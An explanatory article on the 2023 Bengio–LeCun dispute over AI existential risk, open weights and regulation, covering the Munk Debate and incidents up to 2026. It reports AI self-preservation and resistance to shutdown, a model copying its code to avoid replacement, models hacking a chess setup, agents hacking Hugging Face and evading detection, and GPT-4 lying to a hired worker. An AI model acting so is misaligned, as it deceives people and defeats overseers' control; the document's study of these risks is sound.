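# The 2023 dispute between Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun over AI existential risk and open weights

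## Who disagreed, about what, and when?

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's counterpart to the Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton. They won it for their work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which is the basis of today's AI systems. In 2023 Bengio and LeCun disagreed publicly about the dangers of AI. Bengio had come to think that AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it. LeCun told the press that this was absurd. They also disagreed about whether companies should let anyone download powerful models, and about what governments should restrict.

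Bengio and LeCun were old colleagues. LeCun finished his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and in 1988 joined AT&T Bell Labs, where he developed convolutional networks, later the dominant method for analysing images. Bengio also did postdoctoral work at Bell Labs before returning to Montreal in 1993. His later research on attention, a way for a network to weigh the relevant parts of its input, contributed to the transformer design behind ChatGPT. LeCun recalled in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that he and Bengio set up a Canadian research programme, Learning in Machines & Brains, in 2014. A year later they and Hinton published a survey of deep learning in *Nature*.

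In 2023 Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded. LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, where he had created the AI research division in 2013. LeCun has since left Meta. He is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. According to his website, Bengio is still a professor in Montreal and is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

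Meta gave many of its models away, so LeCun's employer had an interest in the debate over open weights. He told the Senate that his work there did not involve developing products or policies, but he also said that he advised the company on AI strategy, so his testimony only partly addresses the concern. His later record is better evidence that the opinions were his own. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in October 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

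### The questions in dispute

The best-known question is whether advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Bengio was mainly concerned about superhuman AI, his term for systems that outperform people on a vast array of tasks. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he compared an AI system's goal to a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so a party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. Likewise, a system can meet the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they meant. Making a system pursue what people intend is the alignment problem, and Bengio called it unsolved. Loss of control would mean that a capable enough system acted against people's interests and they could no longer correct it or shut it down. LeCun expected people to design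 systems this capable safely, or else not to build them.

A separate question concerns open weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, and they are open when the developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. In 2023 both men usually called this "open source". The more immediate worry here is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, which doesn't require a superhuman system. Meta released its first LLaMA language model only to selected researchers, but the weights soon leaked online, and two US senators wrote to ask whether the company had been irresponsible, according to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023).

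Bengio and LeCun also disagreed about regulation. Bengio wanted licences for work on highly capable systems and limits on who could obtain the models. LeCun opposed regulation that would hold back research and development, but not all regulation. In his testimony, he asked democracies to agree on common AI standards and praised the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House.

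A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Someone can dismiss the risk of extinction and still want a model kept private because it would help people who write malware. LeCun himself told the senators that not every model can or should be open.

### The public record of 2023

- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio signed it and LeCun did not.
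- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, and again LeCun did not.
- 22 June: At the Munk Debate in Toronto, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it.
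- 18 July: Meta released Llama 2, the successor to the leaked model, and this time published the weights on purpose.
- 25 July: Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and asked for binding national and international rules.
- August: Bengio published an essay about his change of mind.
- 19 September: LeCun testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee and defended the open sharing of AI models.
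- October: The two men argued on Facebook about AI safety and open publication.
- Late October to early November: Around the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November, LeCun used X to accuse the heads of leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, that is, of shaping the rules to their own firms' advantage. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, used the summit to name Bengio as head of a new international report on the science of AI safety.

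LeCun's name appeared on the pause letter for a time, but somebody had added it falsely. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that the names of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were also falsely added. The institute then corrected the list. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. He later deleted the post, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*. Bengio did sign, and his name is first among the prominent signatories in the institute's copy, which counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The letter is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates his signature to 29 March.

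People could sign the letter without predicting extinction. Its questions covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". It called on labs to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. At a press conference, Bengio defended the six-month pause as time for governments and other bodies to learn how to audit such systems, and spoke of concentrated power and threats to democracy. So when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cited Bengio's signature against LeCun on Twitter, LeCun could reply that Bengio was worried about catastrophic disruptions, including political ones. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* records the exchange.

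The Statement on AI Risk left less room for that reading because it is entirely about extinction. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* confirmed that Hinton and Bengio headed the list and LeCun was not on it. His absence alone would prove little, because no leader at Meta signed. But he had recently posted that AI researchers mostly reacted to such "prophecies of doom" by "face palming", as Mobile World Live noted. Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that, at a press event in Paris two weeks after the Statement, LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

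### How Bengio changed his mind

Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes Bengio as saying that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, gives the fullest account of what happened in between.

Bengio had known the argument for AI existential risk for years. Before it was published, he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on the danger of AI that does not share human aims. He followed the reasoning but continued his work because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, the systems in his own laboratory were too incompetent to seem dangerous, and he expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arrived.

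When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more struck by how well it worked. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on what he calls "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. He thought the basic design had probably not changed, and that the gain came from more computing power and from longer training or better data. He had also spent over two years on his own method for supplying the reasoning that such models lacked. If scale alone had brought the field this far, and the missing part might be close, he could no longer keep his old estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He changed it to 5 to 20 years, at 90% confidence, or between 2028 and 2043.

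Two further considerations made Bengio's shorter forecast alarming to him. The first, which he took from Hinton, was that a machine using the principles of human intelligence would surpass human intelligence, because computers calculate exactly and share what they have learned far faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. The second was that people could easily redirect an existing model. A little extra training, or just a prompt, could make a harmless system serve malicious ends, and the program AutoGPT had shown that a chatbot could become an agent that pursues goals on the internet. Bengio began reading AI safety research and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

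Much of this rests on the forecast, which is a personal judgement. Bengio concedes that no mathematical model can settle how the technology will develop, and that nobody has statistics on living with machines cleverer than people. LeCun too told the Senate that the same systems' performance had surprised him, but he drew the opposite lesson. He thought the fluency of language models could make them look close to human intelligence when they were far from it.

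On 31 May the BBC wrongly reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and Taylor repeated the word in June. Bengio denies having said it. He told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful, and he was by then asking whether his research still matched his values. He has since become harder on himself, writing in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that he had fallen for years into "motivated reasoning", believing whatever let him continue the work he loved.

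### Why colleagues with similar values disagree

That self-diagnosis is also central to the 2023 essay's explanation of why researchers who know the same facts and share humanist values can disagree so strongly. Bengio argues that people want to think of their work as good, so they dismiss the thought that it could do terrible harm or settle for a reassuring argument. He also points to confirmation bias and the habit of overcommitting to one view, and he counts himself among those at risk. He compares the disagreement to machine learning, where two models can fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions about cases the data don't cover. He thinks the future of AI is such a case. The honest course would then be to give weight to every view consistent with the facts, which rules out both certainty of doom and mocking the other side's fears as science fiction.

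The essay's other explanation concerns what counts as caution, not bias. In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard discussed the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take every precaution. Bengio says that a scientist should avoid claims the evidence cannot support, but that someone who has to make a decision may need to act before the evidence is available.

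I would be a mistake to lean too hard on either account.

Fermi and Szilard accept the same odds in the story, but LeCun did not accept Bengio's. He would not have called the risk preposterous if he had put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. Bias can explain why a person resists a conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is true, so accusations of bias do not settle whether people could control a superhuman machine. Each side can accuse the other of bias. In 2026 LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and that followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffered from "paranoia" that led them to bad decisions.

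### What they agreed on

Bengio and LeCun were closer on when human-level AI might arrive than their quotations suggest. In his July testimony, Bengio wrote that he, Hinton and LeCun all now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. By human-level he meant comparable to people, or better, on most cognitive tasks. This was Bengio's account of LeCun's view, and LeCun's own statements that year suggested the later end of the range. In Paris, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but that it would not happen for many years. He gave no date in his September testimony.

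Bengio testified that he and LeCun both thought researchers had mostly worked out intuitive intelligence but still lacked parts of reasoning, whereas Hinton believed the field probably had all the necessary ingredients already. LeCun told the senators much the same, pointing out that a child can readily learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which no AI system of the time could match. Bengio and LeCun differed over how long the gap would last, since Bengio's own research led him to think a breakthrough could be near.

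Neither man thought the systems of 2023 were an existential threat. LeCun said that human-level AI had not been invented yet. Bengio told Mannie (2023) that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to reason through any task a person could, did not exist yet, though "we have something that's approaching it". In his testimony, he described loss of control as a danger that could emerge in as little as a few years. He also warned that bad actors could already misuse existing models and that no advanced system was "demonstrably safe" against loss of control.

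The two men disagreed about what to do while the danger was still in the future. LeCun compared demanding safety guarantees to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Bengio had once similarly thought that nobody could design safeguards for systems that were still unknown. But in July 2023 he told the Senate that human-level AI might be less than five years away, and that scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely need longer than that to prepare.

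## Could people keep control of AI smarter than themselves?

Bengio called for early preparation because, he argued, people could lose control of a machine they had built. LeCun thought this argument applied only to badly designed machines, and he expected engineers to design better ones.

### Bengio's argument

In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio distinguished a goal, meaning the outcome people want, from a system's skill at producing outcomes. He said researchers can make progress on either without the other. Engineers routinely give learning machines new goals, so a more intelligent system does not automatically have better ones.

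People also struggle to write down goals that cover everything they want, which was the point of Bengio's comparison with contracts. A system that understood people better would not remove the problem, just as a contractor may know what the client meant and still stick to the wording. In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio gave the example of corporations. Society wants useful goods and services from them but tells them to maximise profit within the law, so some find loopholes, pollute and pay the fine, or lobby to change the law. He thought even a slight mismatch between instructions and intentions could do great harm if the system was much more powerful than the people instructing it.

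Survival then becomes a subgoal, which a system pursues because it helps with its main goal. In an interview recorded just before the Munk Debate, Bengio told Griffiths (2023) that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal because a system has to last long enough to achieve it. Controlling its surroundings is also useful, and could mean pleasing or fooling the people around it.

A capable system might therefore conclude that it must not let anyone turn it off. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio listed reasons people might fail to unplug it. It could gain power too quickly or quietly for anyone to react, or copy itself to other computers, and people who had come to depend on its services might not want it unplugged.

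This argument concerns what could happen, and Bengio wrote in May 2023 that he was claiming only that someone could build such a system, not that someone necessarily would. The least certain step is from survival being a useful subgoal to a system resisting shutdown. A system might plan too poorly to identify staying switched on as useful, or it might have another goal, such as obeying its operators, that outweighed survival. Bengio replies that nobody yet knows how to guarantee the second outcome.

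### Putting numbers on the risk

In the FAQ, Bengio broke the danger into four statements and invited readers to give each a probability. All four assume no major change in regulation.

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
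- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of self-preservation.
- **D:** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will still protect people from catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, and the last term is the chance that the defences fail. The probabilities in this table are illustrative and do not come from Bengio or LeCun.

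| Case | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.5% |
| Misalignment very unlikely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.8 | about 5% |
| Defences almost certain to work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | about 0.04% |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.999 | about 0.025% |

In the starting case, the chance of B or C is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. With both changes, the risk is about 300 times lower, although PA is the same. Two people can therefore agree on when superhuman AI will arrive, as Bengio and LeCun roughly did, and still disagree widely about the danger. The gap here comes partly from misalignment but mostly from defence. Making misalignment very unlikely lowers the risk only to about 5% if nothing else changes, because someone could still misuse a system that followed its instructions perfectly.

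The formula treats B and C as independent once A is true. They may not be, since loose control over who can use such systems would make both more likely. The risk in the starting case would be 5% if B and C always happened together, and 10% if they never did. The result also covers more than extinction, because Bengio counted severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic.

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

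LeCun had a design in mind that he thought would make misalignment unlikely. He set it out in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and by July 2023 LeCun (2023) was presenting it in his slides as "objective-driven AI". An autoregressive language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from what came before. An objective-driven system would plan before it acted. One module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts what would follow from each possible series of actions. The system scores the predicted results and carries out the actions with the lowest total cost:

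total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

The task cost is high when the system fails to do its job, and the guardrail costs are high when it does something its designers want to prevent. Suppose a robot is fetching coffee. The shortest route has a task cost of 1, but the robot would knock over a child on the way, which adds a guardrail cost of 100. A longer route has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost, so the robot takes it. In his paper, LeCun puts the basic drives in an "intrinsic cost" that neither learning nor outside interference can change.

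LeCun told Griffiths in June 2023 that this was "a potential solution, which we haven't built", and that therefore nobody knew if it worked. A few sentences later, he said: "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, argues that the hard part is writing the cost function, which sets the system's goals. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that more than half of the body of LeCun's paper is about the world model, which makes the system competent. LeCun's paper gives far less space to what those goals should be. It suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying praise and disliking human suffering.

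Byrnes thinks the first group of drives would work against human control. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from cutting off its electricity, which is an example of Bengio's survival subgoal. The social drives are meant to counter this, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write them. Designers could pay people to label videos for signs of human happiness and praise, train a network to predict the labels, and then freeze it. The system would then search for whatever scored well, which might include keeping people on a heroin drip while they thanked it, or making videos with odd textures that the network mistakenly scored highly. Freezing the network would stop the system from rewriting its drives, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them, and a system that planned better would be more likely to find those mistakes.

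LeCun's paper was a broad sketch, and Byrnes admits he was guessing how LeCun would fill in the details. He thinks the design could lead to controllable AI if somebody solved this problem. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the design that might solve it. Until someone shows that such changes work, objective-driven AI still faces Bengio's contract problem, because a guardrail, like a contract clause, has to cover situations its author did not foresee.

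### LeCun's other arguments

With his turbojet comparison, LeCun also predicted that AI would become safe as jets had, through long and difficult engineering. He went further in Seoul in October 2026, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Bengio had answered a similar argument about the Wright brothers in his FAQ. He wrote that AI was well past that stage because ChatGPT had over 100 million users, and that governments could require licences, audits and capability tests without knowing the final design. His testimony raises a stronger objection, that people tend to close loopholes only after something has gone wrong, and with superhuman AI they may have only a few chances to get it right. Engineers could learn from jet crashes and improve the design because the rest of humanity survived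 them.

LeCun also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He told Griffiths that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, as baboons and chimpanzees did, while orangutans did not and have no such desire. He said people could likewise build machines that were "subservient to us". This is a good reply to the claim that clever machines will want power for its own sake, but Bengio's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because control would be useful to a system whatever its goal. Bengio borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, that people are driving gorillas to extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio added that when he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means only that it behaves as if it were pursuing what its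 training rewarded, and makes no claim about consciousness or humanlike desires.

LeCun expected progress to be gradual, too. Developers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and make them smarter step by step. They could switch a system off at any stage. LeCun made the same point about gradual progress at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Deepali's *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit* (2026). Bengio accepted that slow progress would give society a chance to adapt. He worried most that someone might find a better algorithm and run it with the enormous computing power and data companies already had, causing a sudden jump in intelligence. Neither man can rule out the other's scenario, and a long run of gradual progress would not show that the next step would be small.

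LeCun's fallback argument was that if people could not make such a system safe, they would not build it. Customers would not want dangerous machines, so companies would have no reason to make them. He gave the examples of nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets, which people had abandoned as too dangerous. Bengio replied in the FAQ that people can be greedy, malicious or simply wrong about what is safe. In 1945 scientists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite some uncertainty over whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The Orion example also gives Bengio some support, because the project ended partly through an agreement between governments, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space.

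### The bet against language models

LeCun's own opinion of language models makes it harder to trust that people will stop in time. He told Griffiths that autoregressive models were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years, by June 2028, once developers had something more controllable that could reason and plan.

As of December 2026, leading companies still build their main products on language models. In January, LeCun was still warning that the industry's reliance on them was leading to a "dead end", according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). Developers have also trained the models to do some of what he said they lacked. Bengio's September 2026 post describes how they learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering, and to carry out tasks with software tools. LeCun has not lost the bet yet, but to win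 it he would need companies to abandon their most successful technology within about eighteen months. His own alternative is at an earlier stage, with his company, AMI Labs, building world models for industry, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

So companies spent three and a half years making a design that LeCun considered unsafe more powerful. He can answer that he never expected it to reach human-level intelligence, so its flaws matter less. In Seoul he said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, and that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) to avoid dangerous answers. But Bengio's FAQ lists coding and hacking among the skills that would make a superhuman system dangerous, and he didn't think a system had to beat people at everything to be a threat. Fine-tuning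 also has limits. Bengio pointed out in May 2023 that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months.

### Misbehaving models in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Bengio's survival subgoal was largely a theoretical prediction, but in *How to Make AI Safe*, Bengio (2025) could describe experiments. In one, a model that learned it would be replaced inserted its code into the computer where the new version would run. In another, models that were about to lose at chess hacked the computer to win. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he also reported in New Delhi in February 2026 that advanced systems had tried to resist shutdown in the laboratory and had behaved differently when they knew researchers were testing them.

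These findings are evidence against the idea that a machine will protect itself only if someone builds in that instinct. They are much weaker evidence that people could not stop such a machine. Bengio acknowledged that the examples he gave in 2025 came from controlled settings and had no major consequences.

The reason the models behaved this way also matters. In his September 2026 post, Bengio offers two explanations for self-preservation and thinks both may contribute. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and control their circumstances. Trial-and-error training then rewards them for reaching goals, and staying in operation helps them do that. LeCun's design might avoid much of the problem if imitation is the main cause, since he wants systems to learn largely from video. But it would have the same problem if models preserve themselves mainly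 because survival is useful, since it too searches for whatever actions best meet its objectives. These causes are hard to separate in experiments on language models that have had both kinds of training.

By 2026 the misbehaviour had also occurred outside experiments. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without a person directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and other recent incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes.

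LeCun may be right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents, and Bengio also holds developers responsible and says that such behaviour isn't inevitable. But in 2023 LeCun had relied on the sandbox to keep gradual progress safe, and one of the world's leading AI companies then failed to build one that contained the agents. His explanation also fits Bengio's argument, because an agent that does what someone asked by a method nobody wanted is following the letter of its instructions but not their intent.

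Bengio and LeCun disagree about what happened in the recent incidents and about the remedy. Bengio writes that agents tried to evade detection and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that they were only following instructions. LeCun wants better system design and human oversight. Bengio thinks such incidents could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them, though he presents his account of the causes as hypotheses.

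### Does AI need goals?

In New Delhi, Bengio proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would understand and predict the world without goals or intentions of its own. He had described the idea in his 2023 FAQ as a system that would answer questions by estimating how probable each answer was, given the available data, and would take no other action in the world. It would have no reason to preserve itself because it would not be trying to achieve anything. He was "quite confident" that people could build a useful, safe superhuman system of this kind.

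LeCun's design takes the opposite approach by giving the system objectives, through which people would control it. Without them, it would have nothing to plan for. Bengio thinks the danger begins with a badly written objective and would grow if the system planned well.

Bengio pointed out a difficulty with his own proposal. Someone could combine a goalless system with a simple program that asked it questions and acted on the answers, which would create an agent with goals. AutoGPT had already done this with ChatGPT. Companies and armies also have reason to want agents, since agents can do more for them than systems that only answer questions. Bengio concluded that a recipe for safe AI would not be enough without some way to make sure people followed it.

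## What did the Munk Debate show?

Bengio and LeCun debated these questions on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, as part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of twice-yearly public debates. The event sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, and 3M Health Information Systems' *AI talk* estimated the audience at about 3,000. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it alongside Max Tegmark of MIT, who had helped lead the call for a six-month pause. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

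According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-written summary of the recording, Tegmark spoke first, followed by LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell. Each had six minutes, then three for a rebuttal. After about forty minutes of open discussion, they gave closing statements in reverse order. Rudyard Griffiths, who had interviewed all four beforehand, moderated. The debate used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers more than extinction, so Bengio and Tegmark did not have to show that AI might kill everyone.

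### Tegmark's three routes to catastrophe

Tegmark told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three basic ways. One is rogue AI, a system that relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't match human goals. Bengio shared this concern. Another is malicious use. Even an AI that always obeyed its owner would be dangerous if the owner wanted to kill as many people as possible, as some mass shooters do.

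The remaining route is competition, which Tegmark thought was the most obvious and the least discussed. If AI did every job better than people, companies with human workers and chief executives would lose to companies that replaced them with AI. Armies with human generals would lose to armies with AI generals, and countries with human governments would fall behind those governed by AI. People would give up power gradually, through decisions that were each sensible, until they were neither in control nor economically useful.

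LeCun's main answer, that engineers could make machines subservient, addresses rogue AI better than it addresses competition, because a subservient machine could still take the jobs of its owner's competitors, and then the owner's job. Mitchell addressed competition more directly by doubting that AI would become capable enough to replace people in every part of life. On stage, opponents of the motion pointed out that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. Supporters answered that workers had moved from physical to mental work when machines became stronger than they were, but would have no similar alternative if machines also became cleverer.

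LeCun responded to concerns about malicious use by arguing that good people would have more powerful AI than bad people because they are more numerous and better funded. He pointed out that social networks already used AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He accepted on stage that an attacker sometimes has the advantage, but saw no reason to think this would always be true of AI. Steven Byrnes objected that good people cannot defend themselves with powerful, obedient AI if nobody knows how to build it.

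### Mitchell's case

Mitchell argued that today's systems have no desires or agency, and that people readily imagine a mind behind anything that talks. This was a reasonable description of the chatbots of 2023, but it fits later agents, such as those that hacked Hugging Face, less well, though whether they wanted anything is a separate question.

She also thought that reports exaggerated what AI could do. Her example was a New York Times story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker about being visually impaired. Mitchell told Griffiths that GPT-4 couldn't access the web, and that a person had typed everything in and suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

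The Alignment Research Center evaluated GPT-4 before its release, and the test log partly supports Mitchell. When GPT-4 met another CAPTCHA and proposed handing it to a second copy of itself, a researcher stepped in. But the log also shows GPT-4 writing out its reasoning and composing messages to the worker, and nobody had told it to lie. Mitchell was right that the model had not acted alone, but it came up with the lie itself, and that was the most worrying part of the story.

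Mitchell also argued that a machine cannot be smarter than people in every respect and still lack the common sense to understand what they mean. If somebody asked it to fix climate change, it would know that they did not want it to kill everyone. She had said much the same in an earlier podcast debate with Stuart Russell, as *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* recounts. But as with Bengio's contracts, a machine could understand what people mean and still not do it. Byrnes made the same point using the example of sociopaths, some of whom know that murder is wrong but do not care.

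Mitchell considered malicious use the only plausible route to catastrophe, but she did not think it was an existential threat. She argued that terrorists can already find weapons information online, and that any attack would have to get through layers of protection from society's institutions and technologies. Tegmark thought AI could change this by doing a year's research in hours, which would make it the fastest way to invent a new biological weapon. Mitchell's point about existing information applies less well to a weapon that nobody has invented yet.

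She wanted scientific evidence, and said that researchers had been wrongly predicting superintelligent machines since the 1950s and 1960s. Bengio replied with a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary teapot orbiting in space that nobody can disprove. He said there was no evidence for the teapot, but there was clear evidence that machines were becoming more intelligent. That trend is evidence that superhuman AI might come, but weaker evidence about whether people could control it.

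### Two different reasons to oppose the motion

LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side but disagreed about the future of AI. LeCun thought human-level AI was coming, possibly through his own research, and that people would make it safe. Mitchell thought it was too far away to take seriously, and also expected LeCun's research programme to fail. Tegmark compared the debate to a boat trip in which Bengio warned of a waterfall ahead, Mitchell doubted there was one, and LeCun was confident they would work out what to do when they got closer.

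Mitchell and LeCun therefore made separate cases against the motion. Faster progress than Mitchell expected would undermine her main reason for opposing it, but LeCun could accept such progress and still oppose the motion. Evidence that safety was harder than expected would weaken LeCun's argument more than hers. *Munk Debate on AI*, an October 2025 post, expresses regret that the organisers did not choose a second opponent who shared LeCun's view and could defend it in detail. Much of the debate was instead about whether superhuman AI was a realistic prospect, and on that question LeCun was closer to Bengio than to Mitchell.

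### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting app failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. He called the result a draw for the time being and promised to email ballots to everyone who had bought a ticket.

Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reported an early result of 61% in favour of the motion, which the organisers later replaced with 64%. Munk Debates' results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners by a swing of three points.

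Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote does not show this, because 3 percentage points was only the net change. The result would have been the same if 13 percent had moved from yes to no and 10 percent from no to yes.

Such a small shift also can't show whose arguments were better. Nobody has published how many people returned the emailed ballots, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. If 300 of the 3,000 had replied, even a random sample could easily have been off by five points in either direction. The true shift could also have been larger than the official one. Von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage and got almost a tie.

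Even an exact vote count would have measured only persuasion. Von Wendt, who strongly supported Bengio's side, speculated that Mitchell's outright dismissal of the danger had made LeCun seem moderate by comparison. If so, that contrast swayed some people, but it has no bearing on whether LeCun was right.

Another number caused confusion. Von Wendt's summary originally said that Bengio put the probability of existential risk at 10 to 50%. Bengio corrected this in a comment. The figure was for superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement learning researchers, who study how machines learn by trial and error. Most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety.

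In Bengio's formula, the chance that superhuman AI becomes available is only the first factor. If that chance is 10 to 50% and the other factors keep their illustrative values from the starting case above, the risk of catastrophe is 1.5 to 7.5%.

### How the two sides talked past each other

Five days after the debate, Byrnes listed five ways the speakers had talked past each other. He supported the motion, but his list includes complaints about both teams.

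The question most relevant to Bengio and LeCun's dispute is whether future safety work counts when judging if a threat exists. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in cities. An outside observer can say that fire rarely spreads through a modern city, while the fire chief treats it as a very serious threat, and both are right because the fire service does its job. Bengio told LeCun on stage that proposing solutions to the safety problem meant admitting "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

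Byrnes thought this caused only a little of the confusion, but it could have determined how people voted. Two people could agree that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without safety work and 0.1% with it, and still reasonably vote opposite ways. The resolution also set no minimum probability for a threat. Tegmark said his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk negligible and compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, which is both negligible and above zero.

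This ambiguity does not explain away the disagreement between Bengio and LeCun, who also differed over whether the safety work would succeed.

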